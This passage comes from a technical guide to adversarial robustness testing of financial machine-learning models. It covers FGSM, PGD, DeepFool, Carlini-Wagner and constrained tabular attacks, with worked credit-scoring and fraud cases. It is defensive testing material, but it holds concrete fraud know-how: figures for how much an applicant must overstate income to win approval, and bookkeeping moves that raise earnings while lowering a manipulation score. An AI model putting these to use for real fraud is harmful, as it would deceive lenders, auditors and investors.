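| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075; 0 | 0.433; 0 | 0.079; 93.7 | 0.412; 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005; 0 | 0.626; 0 | 0.440; 17.0 | 0.501; 13.0 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598; 0 | 0.598; 0 | not run | not run |

A tester who applied the rules only after attacking the Lending Club model would have counted about four successful attacks and might have called the model safe, while an attacker who followed the rules from the start would have had more than 2,800. In CCFD, which served as a control, the columns are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them and filtering changes nothing.

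The filtered PR-AUC is easy to misread. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, no attacked record passed the filter, yet the filtered PR-AUC exactly equals the PR-AUC before the attack, so it evidently describes unaltered records.

The figure of 3.7 is also weak evidence about CAPGD as published, which includes penalties and repairs, because FraudBench's unconstrained runs enforce no rules during the attack. Those runs show what happens when a tester leaves the rules out, which is easy to do with software written for images.

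Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) corrected a similar misreading with *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks on tabular data. Their attack reached a success rate of 87.6% under the same kind of rules that earlier researchers had used. The earlier attacks were less suited to tabular data and succeeded at most 60% of the time, which led those researchers to conclude that the rules themselves make models more robust.

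### Why the mask had opposite effects

Restricting the attacker raised the number of feasible flips on Lending Club and nearly eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. On Lending Club, 73.2% of the flips under projection were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,829 flips, feasible or not. With the mask, the total was 2,832, all of them feasible. The total barely changed because a borrower supplies fields that the model relies on, such as the loan amount, income, purpose and term. The mask probably made the remaining flips feasible by freezing fields whose rules the projection did not repair, such as the number of open accounts.

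On IEEE-CIS, 47.4% of the flips under projection were feasible, for a total of about 198. The mask cut that total to 4.3. Most of the useful signal in the dataset seems to lie in fields that the payment platform fills in, which a fraudster can't edit.

FraudBench's low success rate on IEEE-CIS may owe as much to the form of its budget as to the mask, so it is weak evidence that fraudsters can do little against a model trained on that dataset. With a budget of 0.1, one-hot repair returns every category to its original value, so the projected attacks never switched a device, an email domain or a card. Kireev and colleagues changed only those three fields on the same dataset and succeeded on 45% of transactions for $10 or less. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and Kireev and colleagues appear to have balanced the classes.

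Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for very rare fraud. By the stated proportions, the CCFD test set holds about 5,700 payments, only about ten of them fraudulent. Before the attack, PR-AUC varies between seeds by ±0.189 on CCFD and ±0.003 on Lending Club, so the Lending Club result is much more reliable.

The paper also describes the budget as a first stress test that needs to be supplemented with budgets measured in money. The experiment assigns no cost to a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, whether the attacker changes a loan's purpose or forges an income. The counts of flipped predictions also include false alarms, which an attacker rarely wants.

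### Writing the constraint list

1. List the fields as they stand before any encoding, and note who writes each one: the attacker, the firm or an outside body.
2. For each field the attacker writes, copy the permitted values from the form or the product terms. The extremes of the training data are a poor substitute, because the next genuine applicant may exceed them.
3. Read the code that computes the model's inputs. Write down every formula and the field that gives way.
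4. Mark the fields the attacker can move indirectly. A fraudster can't edit the count of this week's payments on a card, but every new payment raises it.
5. Price each change, guessing low, and note which costs the attacker pays once and which for every record.
6. Translate the rules and the mask into the model's columns and build them into the attack. Then check the finished records against both the rules and the budget, since a repair can push a field past its limit. FraudBench repairs each record after enforcing the budget, so this can happen to its instalments.

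Software can suggest rules that staff have forgotten. CaFA searches a dataset for values that almost never occur together. In one of its examples, from phishing detection, a page can't have 100% of its links empty and 20% of them leading to other sites. The search allows a few exceptions because real data contain malformed rows. A person should still review each suggestion, since an attacker may try a combination that nobody has submitted yet.

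Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a list of rules by its completeness, meaning that genuine records pass, and its soundness, meaning that impossible records fail. Running the list on genuine records that were not used to write it tests completeness. If many fail, a rule is too strict or the data are faulty. Rounding is a common cause. The instalment formula gives 332.1431, so a test for exact equality would reject a genuine instalment of 332.14. Breaking one rule at a time in genuine records, for instance by changing only the loan amount, tests soundness. The list should reject every altered record.

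The attack results can reveal other mistakes. If no successful record changes a category, the budget is probably blocking such changes. If the success rate drops sharply when the mask is applied, the mask may have frozen a field that the attacker can change indirectly. If many successful records make the applicant younger, the mask does not restrict age. Testers can also enter a sample of the successful records into a test copy of the real application or payment form. Each record that the form rejects points to a missing rule.

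## Running a single-step attack

A tester with white-box access and a finished list of constraints can run the simplest gradient attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), in a few lines of code. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

### Deriving the step

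For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores any curve in the loss.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere from −ε to ε without using up the allowance of the other features. The best choice is therefore ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

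x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

The sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The estimated rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

Because the budget is L∞, a feature with a tiny gradient moves as far as the most influential one. With an L2 budget, the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, so influential features move further.

To aim for a particular output, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. If the model has only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks change the input in the same way.

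### Why small changes add up

In a linear model, FGSM changes each feature so that all the changes shift the weighted sum in the same direction. The total shift therefore reaches εmn, the upper limit that Goodfellow and colleagues derived, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. The shift grows with n.

Random errors of the same size mostly cancel. If each feature moves up or down by ε at random and the weights are similar in size, the sum typically shifts by about εm√n. The order-book models of Goldblum and colleagues started from 6,000 numbers. In a linear model with that many inputs, an aligned perturbation would shift the sum about 77 times (√6,000) as far as random noise. A model can therefore perform well on noisy data and still fail under attack.

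Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which slows this growth but does not stop it. Suppose the features are independent and standardised, the weights are equal in size, and the weighted sum has a standard deviation of s across records. Then m is s/√n and the attack shifts the sum by εs√n. With 6,000 features and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.7 standard deviations. Neighbouring snapshots of an order book are nearly identical, so the features are far from independent and the figure for a real trading model could be very different.

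Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make a network easier to train. In one experiment, a single step with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. A network trained on images with random noise of ±0.25 still misclassified 86.2% under the same attack.

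Later measurements count against this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at boundaries, and if the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The attack can still work, because the slope can change at each boundary and still point roughly the same way, but a tester can't assume the gradient at the original record holds for the whole step.

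### One step on a loan application

An invented logistic regression scores default risk from four standardised features:

z = −0.9 × income + 0.7 × loan amount − 0.5 × months employed + 1.1 × past delinquencies − 0.5

The risk is σ(z), and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. An applicant who will default has the values (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.4). The sum z (the logit) is 0.62, so the risk is 0.650 and the lender refuses. The gradient of the loss is (0.650 − 1) times the weights.

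| Feature | Weight | Original value | Gradient of the loss | Value after one step, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.315 | −0.1 |
| Loan amount | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.245 | 0.4 |
| Months employed | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.175 | −0.2 |
| Past delinquencies | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.385 | 0.3 |

The absolute weights add up to 3.2, so the step lowers the logit by 0.32, to 0.30, and the risk to 0.574. The lender still refuses. A borrower can't edit past delinquencies, so a realistic test freezes them with the mask (1, 1, 1, 0). The remaining absolute weights add up to 2.1, so the risk falls only to 0.601.

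No other attack with the same per-feature limit ε could raise the loss more than FGSM does. The loss is curved, but it rises whenever the logit falls, and the logit is linear in the features. Each feature can therefore lower the logit by at most ε times its absolute weight, and FGSM reaches that maximum for every feature at once. Ten steps of 0.01 would end at the same point because the signs of the gradient never change.

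For a linear model, the tester can also calculate the smallest budget ε that gets an applicant approved. The logit has to fall by 0.62, which requires ε = 0.62/3.2 = 0.194 with all four features and 0.62/2.1 = 0.295 with the mask. Repeating this for every refused applicant shows how many are close to approval, which is more informative than a success rate at a single ε.

If one standard deviation is $40,000 of income, $10,000 of loan and 60 months of employment, the masked attack requires the applicant to overstate income by about $11,800 and employment by about 18 months, and to request about $2,950 less. An applicant might prefer to falsify only income, which would mean overstating it by 0.62/0.9 = 0.689 standard deviations, or about $27,600. FGSM never produces this change because it is much larger when measured by the L∞ norm.

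### Attacking a forecast of Google's share price

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) used FGSM against a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for local patterns. The network took in 30 daily changes in Google's share price and predicted a buy or sell signal based on the price 14 days later. They trained it on data from 2006 to 2014 and attacked it on the remaining data, up to 2018.

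As ε increased in ten equal steps from zero to 4.54, the average daily price change in dollars, the network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72. Its accuracy, precision and recall fell sharply, as did the profit in a simulation that traded on its signals. On the training data, which the network predicted much better, the attack caused more than twice the trading loss.

The largest perturbation was substantial, changing each day's input by as much as the price moves on an average day. If all 30 changes had the same sign, they would shift the price by $136 over the window. The network was also a weak target. Its reported loss before the attack was 4.95, while a classifier that always answers 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Unless the 4.95 is a sum over several predictions, the network was often confidently wrong.

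Gallagher and colleagues also tried altering a single day in each window. They built 30 candidates, each with a different day altered by up to $10.40 (two standard deviations of the daily change), and kept the one that gave the highest loss. The total alteration was about a thirteenth of FGSM's, but it did about half as much damage to both profit and the Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure that allows for uneven classes.

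Someone tampering with a data feed could make either kind of change. An attacker who moves the price by trading can affect only the current day, and the researchers note that other investors' trades could push the price back.

Zeng and colleagues describe this work differently in their 2026 survey. They credit the single-day attack to another group, add a second type of network and put the trading loss under FGSM at about $200,000. Gallagher and colleagues tested only the convolutional network, and their text gives no dollar figure for FGSM. The amounts it does give, a profit of $2,748 that became a loss of $915, come from a separate poisoning experiment with false training labels.

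### Time-series tests since 2025

*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, attacked a more modern network that forecasts 20 days of prices from the previous 100. The network was trained on 360 stocks in the S&P 500 index, and the attack altered the prices of 72 others by up to 2% of each stock's median price. FGSM raised the average forecasting error from 2.15 to 2.57. An iterated version, which recomputes the gradient after each of several smaller steps, raised it to 3.38, an increase about three times as large.

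Luszczynski computed the loss from the prices that actually followed, which an attacker would not know in advance. For a forecast ŷ of a single price y, however, the gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y) times the gradient of ŷ, so the true price determines only whether the attack pushes the forecast up or down. An attacker who wants a higher forecast can use x + ε·sign(∇ₓŷ) without knowing y.

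When 30-day windows overlap, each day's price appears in up to 30 successive inputs. If the tester attacks each input separately, as Gallagher and colleagues did, FGSM may raise Tuesday's price in one window and lower it in the next. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that nobody could carry out such an attack, because a day has only one recorded price.

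They add up the gradients from every window that contains a given time and apply the same perturbation to that time in all of them. They tested this on electricity and road-traffic data, limiting each change to 10% of the original value. To make the older attacks consistent, they picked one of the conflicting changes at random for each time. On data from electricity transformers, FGSM then raised the average squared error of four networks by 6.1%, and a ten-step attack with momentum raised it by 6.4%. Adding up the gradients in that ten-step attack raised the error by 10.9%, so consistency mattered far more than the extra steps. The sum includes windows that end after the altered price, which gives the attacker some hindsight.

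A trading test also needs a control, because even an arbitrary price change can reduce returns. *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) summarises an experiment on a profitable simulated system that traded 38 stocks. For each day of a two-year simulation, a separate run slightly altered one stock's price on that day, without using gradients. More than 60% of the alterations lowered the final return, because one different trade affected all the later ones. Running random changes of the same size alongside FGSM shows how much of the damage comes from the gradient.

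### How one step goes wrong

A single step can overshoot when the loss is curved. Suppose that raising one field by u gives a logit of 0.3 − 8u + 40u², as might happen if a network's predicted risk fell with income up to a point and rose beyond it. The risk starts at 0.574 and initially falls as the field increases, so FGSM raises the field. With ε = 0.3, the full step increases the risk to 0.818, whereas a change of 0.1 would have reduced it to 0.475 and won approval. The tester can catch this with little extra computation by scoring several fractions of the step, since an L∞ budget allows any smaller change. This helps little when changing one feature reverses the effect of another, because the step's direction is then wrong.

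FGSM also produces impossible values. In the loan example without the mask, if one standard deviation were 0.8 delinquencies, the step would lower the count by 0.08, and rounding would undo the change. An iterated attack can compensate in later steps, but a single-step attack cannot, so the tester should score each record again after correcting its values.

The gradient of a boosted-tree model is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM returns the original record, and a reported success rate of 0% is not evidence that the model is robust. A very confident neural network can produce the same result. In single-precision arithmetic, a default score rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and the gradient of the loss for a defaulter becomes zero. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the loss avoids this form of gradient masking.

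Because of these failures, a network that withstands FGSM may still be vulnerable to other attacks. On four credit datasets, Ballet and colleagues found that FGSM changed the decision for between 0% and 59% of the test records, depending on the dataset. DeepFool, an iterated attack that looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, succeeded on about 100% of them. A tester who used only FGSM could have declared the network with the 0% result completely robust. FGSM's successful perturbations were also many times larger than DeepFool's, which is consistent with overshooting, although the researchers did not test for it.

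### When to start with a single step

FGSM does better in other comparisons. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found its success rate comparable to DeepFool's in most cases across five datasets. Two of the three models in that study were linear, so a single-step attack would be expected to do well.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural credit model with ε = 0.05. AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower, fell from 0.735 to 0.6584 after one step and to 0.6575 after ten. But one step did only about 55% as much damage as ten to calibration, which is how well predicted risks agree with actual default rates. The paper has a single author and some placeholder references, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it shows that the choice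 of measure can hide a difference between one-step and ten-step attacks.

One step is enough to test a logistic regression with an L∞ budget, provided that the features can move independently. Many credit scorecards don't quite fit this case because they sort income and similar fields into bands and give each band its own points. The score is linear in the points but jumps as income rises, so trying each band in turn is a better test.

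FGSM is a good first attack to run on a neural network because it needs only one gradient per record and helps the tester find mistakes in the setup. A very small step should raise the loss by almost exactly ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). In the loan example with all four features, ε = 0.001 should raise it by 0.00112. If the loss falls, the code probably has a wrong sign or label. If the rise is far too large or small, the tester may have scaled the features twice.

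If FGSM produces feasible records that fool the model, the tester has found a weakness to report. If FGSM fails, the tester should next run an iterated attack with the same budget and mask. That attack should do at least as much damage, and if it does less, its settings or code are probably wrong.

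## Running an optimisation-based attack

An optimisation-based attack can search for either of two things, and the tester should choose between them before choosing software. One search looks for the most damage within a fixed budget:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other looks for the smallest change that gets the attacker the decision they want:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model deciding in the attacker's favour on x + δ

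In both cases x + δ must also be a feasible record. The damage search gives a success rate at one budget, while the smallest-change search gives a distance for every record, which the tester can use to work out the success rate at any budget. For example, an applicant who needs a change of 0.498 fails with a budget of 0.4 and succeeds with 0.5.

Neither search can prove that a model is safe. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A search that finds a successful change of 0.6 may have missed a successful one of 0.3.

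### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the standard damage search, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. On financial records, a full run goes like this:

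1. Start from the original record. In later runs, start from a random point within the budget, changing only the fields the attacker controls.
2. Compute the gradient and multiply it by the mutability mask.
3. Move each remaining column by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, an income that began at −0.2 and has reached −0.07 goes back to −0.1. Under an L2 budget, shrink the whole perturbation: with a budget of 0.25, a change of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, becomes (0.15, 0.20).
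5. Repair the categories and formulas, then check the budget again.
6. Save the record if it is feasible and has the highest loss so far.
7. Stop when the decision flips, if only the success rate matters. To measure the greatest damage, continue until the best loss has stopped improving or the steps run out.

A one-feature example shows why several small steps can beat one large one. Suppose the attacker can change the feature by up to 0.1 and the loss is

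J(δ) = 1 − 100(δ − 0.04)²

The loss on the unaltered record is 0.84. The gradient there is positive, so FGSM raises the feature by the full 0.1, but the loss falls to 0.64, a worse result for the attacker than leaving the record alone. PGD with a step size of 0.02 raises the loss to 0.96 after one step and to the maximum of 1.00 after two. The gradient is then zero, so further steps leave the feature unchanged.

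A badly chosen step size can keep PGD from reaching the peak. With α = 0.03, PGD reaches 0.99 at δ = 0.03, overshoots to 0.96 at δ = 0.06, and then alternates between the two points, which is why it helps to save the best point instead of the last one. Halving the step at δ = 0.03 would have taken the search to 0.9975. Steps can also be too small or too few. For example, a run that starts at δ = −0.1 needs seven steps of 0.02 to reach the peak.

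The loss in this example has a single peak, but a neural network's loss can have many, and PGD climbs whichever is uphill from its starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

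Later tests on images showed that restarts still matter. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 restarts brought accuracy down to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher success rates on all four of its image datasets with just three random starts per image.

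### The smallest change to a loan application

For a linear model, the smallest change under the L2 norm has an exact formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give it as

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

where w holds the weights and f(x) is positive on one side of the decision boundary and negative on the other. The change runs straight from the record to the boundary.

The four-feature credit model from the FGSM example refuses the applicant with a logit of 0.62. With past delinquencies frozen, the remaining weights are −0.9 for income, 0.7 for loan amount and −0.5 for months employed. Their squares add up to 1.55, so δ is −0.62/1.55 = −0.4 times the weights, or (0.36, −0.28, 0.20), and its length is 0.498. In the units used earlier, the applicant overstates income by $14,400, asks to borrow $2,800 less and claims 12 extra months of employment.

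Someone who would rather falsify fewer fields has to change each one more:

| Fields changed | Change, in standard deviations | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Income, loan amount, months employed | +0.36, −0.28, +0.20 | 0.498 |
| Income, loan amount | +0.43, −0.33 | 0.544 |
| Income | +0.689 | 0.689 |

Carlini and Wagner use much the same procedure for their L0 attack. They solve the L2 problem, freeze the features that contributed least, and repeat until the L2 attack no longer works.

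These figures assume a threshold of 0.5, where the logit is zero. For any other threshold t, the tester subtracts ln(t/(1 − t)) from the logit to get f(x). At a threshold of 0.20, the same applicant would need a change of 1.61 instead of 0.498.

DeepFool extends the formula to curved models. It approximates the model as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. The single-field logit from the overshooting example, 0.3 − 8u + 40u², first reaches zero at u = 0.05. DeepFool's successive estimates are 0.0375, 0.0488 and 0.0500. They approach the boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm enlarges the final change by 2%, which is enough for approval. FGSM with ε = 0.3 overshot the entire approved range, which runs from u = 0.05 to u = 0.15.

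On images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller than FGSM's on small datasets and at least ten times smaller on a large one. The comparison favours DeepFool, because it measures L2 length, which FGSM does not try to minimise, and uses one FGSM ε for all images. DeepFool is also not guaranteed to find the smallest change, since it calculates each step only from the nearby slope. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) builds on DeepFool by adding random restarts at half the distance of the best change found so far.

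### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner replace the requirement that the decision must flip with a penalty for not flipping it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

For a credit model with a single logit z and an applicant who wants approval, f is max(z, −κ). The constant c sets how much a refusal counts compared with the size of the change, and κ sets how far past the threshold the attacker wants the logit to go.

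In the loan example with κ = 0, setting c to 0.4 produces too small a change, so the logit falls only to 0.31 and the lender still refuses. At c = 0.8 the logit reaches zero, with the same change of 0.498 that the formula gave. The attack searches for the smallest c that works by raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. On neural networks, if c is too large, the early steps push towards a different decision without limiting the size of the change, so the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary.

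Raising κ makes the result less fragile. With κ = 0.2, the applicant's risk falls to 0.45 instead of 0.50, and the change grows from 0.498 to 0.659. The extra margin helps if the lender might adjust the threshold or the attacker is working on a copy that differs slightly from the real model.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the worst, the ordinary training loss, needed changes about three times as large as the best. When a model is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input, so c must be very large for the search to make progress, and it is then far too large near the boundary. The version above uses logits because they change more evenly.

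Two further details carry over to loan files. To keep a field between its limits l and u, the attack can write the altered value as

x′ = l + (u − l)(1 + tanh v)/2

and search over v, which can be any number. Whole-number fields need rounding at the end, which can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner then tried changing one value at a time until the attack worked again, and on images this never failed. It may fail more often on a loan file, where there are fewer fields to adjust and one extra delinquency is a large change.

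### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* builds the constraints into CAPGD, rather than adding them on as the methods so far do. CAPGD maximises the model's loss minus the penalties for broken constraints. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves raised this objective, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with one-quarter of the previous move, which helps the search keep its direction. After each move, the program repairs the record.

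CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point, and using both starts makes the attack stronger. On Lending Club data, the full attack cut the share of bad loans that the TabTransformer network recognised from 69.5% to 27.1%. With either start removed, the share fell only to 38.0%. For TabNet, the share was 33.1% after the attack with only the random start, 10.8% with only the original record, and 6.3% with both. Some of the gain may simply come from having two tries.

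Simonetto and colleagues introduced MOEVA, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It tries to lower three numbers at once: the model's risk score, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken rules. It starts with many copies of the original, which are better than random records because the original satisfies every rule. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates, randomly alters some of the fields the attacker controls, and favours candidates that no other candidate beats on all three numbers.

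Because MOEVA needs only scores, it also works on tree models. It found feasible records that fooled a random forest for 41.5% of the bad-risk loans it attacked, compared with 97.5% for a neural network with the same AUROC (0.72). The forest may be harder to fool, but its score changes in steps, which gives the search less guidance, so some of the difference may come from the limits of the search.

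CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The table shows the share of bad loans that five neural networks for tabular data still recognised after attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Network | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
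| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |

Neither component is always stronger. A tester who ran only MOEVA would have greatly overestimated VIME's robustness, and one who ran only CAPGD would have done the same with TabTransformer. STG, which learns to ignore some features, resisted both.

CAA can also perform worse with a larger budget. When the budget rose from 1 to 5, the share of bad loans recognised rose from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect search could not have done worse. CAPGD's first step grows with the budget, which may move the search too far from the original record. A tester can avoid the problem by counting a record as broken if any run at that budget or a smaller one broke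 it.

*TabularBench* later ran CAA on more than 200 tabular models in finance, healthcare and security. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied CAPGD and CAA to models that are pretrained on many tables and classify a new record using labelled examples supplied with it. It also ran an "identity attack", which leaves every record unchanged, to separate errors caused by CAPGD and CAA from the models' ordinary mistakes.

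### An attack on company accounts

Some attackers need two results that pull against each other. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, studied a company that falsifies its annual report. The company wants higher earnings per share, which attract investors:

EPS = (net income − preferred dividends) / common shares outstanding

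The attacker also wants to lower the company's M-score, a long-established measure of how likely a company is to have manipulated its earnings. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight accounting ratios. A score of −2.50 suggests honest accounts, and one above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The largest weight, 4.679, applies to the ratio of non-cash income to total assets. Invented profit brings in no cash, so adding invented profit worth 2% of total assets raises the score by about 0.09 unless other ratios offset it.

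Accounts must also add up, so the researchers arranged the figures as a tree in which totals follow from their components. Changing long-term debt therefore changes total liabilities automatically. The attack could alter the figures only through bookkeeping moves seen in real frauds, which the team chose with accountants and a lawyer. For example, a fake sale adds the same amount to sales and to money owed by customers, and recording an expense as a property purchase lowers costs and raises assets.

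Ordinary PGD performed poorly because optimising for earnings usually raised the M-score, while optimising for the M-score usually lowered earnings. Averaging the two goals did not help, partly because their scales can differ by a factor of up to 1,000. The paper's own attack, MVMO, compresses each change with a logarithm and then gives more weight to whichever goal is doing worse.

Suppose the search has raised EPS by $2 but also raised the M-score by 0.5. With improvements counted as negative, the compressed changes are −ln 3 and +ln 1.5. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, 1/3 and 1.5, so the M-score gets 82% of the weight in the next step.

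The data covered 979 yearly filings from 402 US companies with confirmed accounting fraud. The table shows the share of filings in which each attack both raised EPS and lowered the M-score, under four limits on how far any basic figure could change.

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on EPS only | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| PGD on M-score only | 4.6% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
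| PGD on the average of both | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| MVMO | 49.1% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 63.8% |

According to the abstract, MVMO finds 20 times more successful attacks than standard methods. That is roughly right compared with PGD on the average, but the advantage over PGD on EPS alone is four to seven times.

An attack also counts as successful if it raises EPS and lowers the M-score by any amount, however small, so a company could succeed and still score above −1.78. Raff and colleagues found many filings where MVMO could barely change either number.

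The abstract reports earnings inflated by 100–200% in about half of cases, but the average at the 40% limit was 57.6%. Each percentage is the change in earnings divided by the average absolute value of the old and new figures. An increase of 57.6% on this scale is a rise of about 81% for positive earnings. Any move from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, even from a loss of one cent to a profit of one cent.

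The attack assumes a company that knows the published formula, controls its own filing and is willing to break the law. It does nothing to deceive auditors, who check the figures separately. The 40% limit is not extreme, since one real fraud the researchers cite changed a figure by more than 70%. They also left out some sub-accounts that a real company could have used.

A company might face a fraud model it did not plan for. When the MVMO search left out a second published model, the S-score, 27% to 37% of filings still met all three goals. Including the S-score raised this to between 43% and 63%.

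### When the gradient misleads

All the gradient attacks above can fail on a weak model if its gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. For example, multiplying every weight and the constant in the credit model by 100 leaves all its decisions at a threshold of 0.5 the same, and the smallest change that flips the applicant's decision is still 0.498. But the applicant's logit is now 62, well past the point where the gradient of the loss becomes zero, so FGSM returns the original record, and so does PGD if it starts there. A tester relying on these two attacks would wrongly report that the scaling had made the model robust.

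Defensive distillation misled researchers in a similar way in 2016. It trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the defence had mostly made the logits larger, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The researchers identified three causes, all of which can occur in a financial system that nobody designed as a defence:

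- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding income to the nearest $5,000 before scoring makes the gradient for income zero almost everywhere. The attack can compute the score with the rounding and the gradient as if the rounding were not there.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the system adds randomness, for instance by choosing one of several models for each payment. Averaging the gradient over many runs gives a usable direction.
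- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use, usually because the calculation passes through many stages. Rewriting the problem in terms of other variables can avoid those stages.

### Checking a failed attack

If a gradient attack finds few adversarial examples, the tester should check whether the model is robust or the attack missed examples that exist. The checks below draw on the warning signs in Athalye and colleagues and a longer list in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). Each comparison should use the same records, constraints and budget, unless it tests the effect of changing the budget.

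| Check | Result that casts doubt on the original attack |
|---|---|
| Run ten times as many steps | The success rate keeps rising |
| Add random restarts | New records keep falling |
| Run FGSM | One step beats many |
| Run a gradient-free search, or score many random changes | It breaks records that the gradient attack could not |
| Transfer an attack from a similar model | It beats the attack on the model itself |
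| Greatly increase the budget | The success rate stays flat or falls |

With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack on an image model should succeed every time. This may not hold for loan files, because a model that relies heavily on credit-bureau data may refuse some applicants whatever they write on the form. The tester should lift the mask and the range limits for this check, then restore them.

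Adding steps and restarts can reveal that a search stopped too early, but it helps little when the gradient is zero everywhere, so gradient-free and transfer attacks are the most useful checks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAPGD left the accuracy of all five models unchanged on a network-traffic dataset with 360 rules linking its fields, while MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0.0%. The TabTransformer results on Lending Club show a milder version of this pattern. Masked gradients and difficult constraints could explain both results equally well, but in either case the gradient attack made the model look more robust than it was.

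*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign, a large gap between single-step attacks and stronger ones. This gap is weak evidence on its own because ordinary curvature can also produce it. In the one-feature example, FGSM did worse than making no change and PGD reached the maximum, although the gradient was correct at every point.

A model can also pass the checks and still be masking its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that add random noise to a network. Researchers had begun to treat the five signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, although the original paper warned that they might not cover every case. It is therefore safer to report which attacks the model withstood, with the steps, restarts and budget of each, and to count a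 record as broken if any attack succeeded on it.

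## Running a query-based attack when there are no gradients

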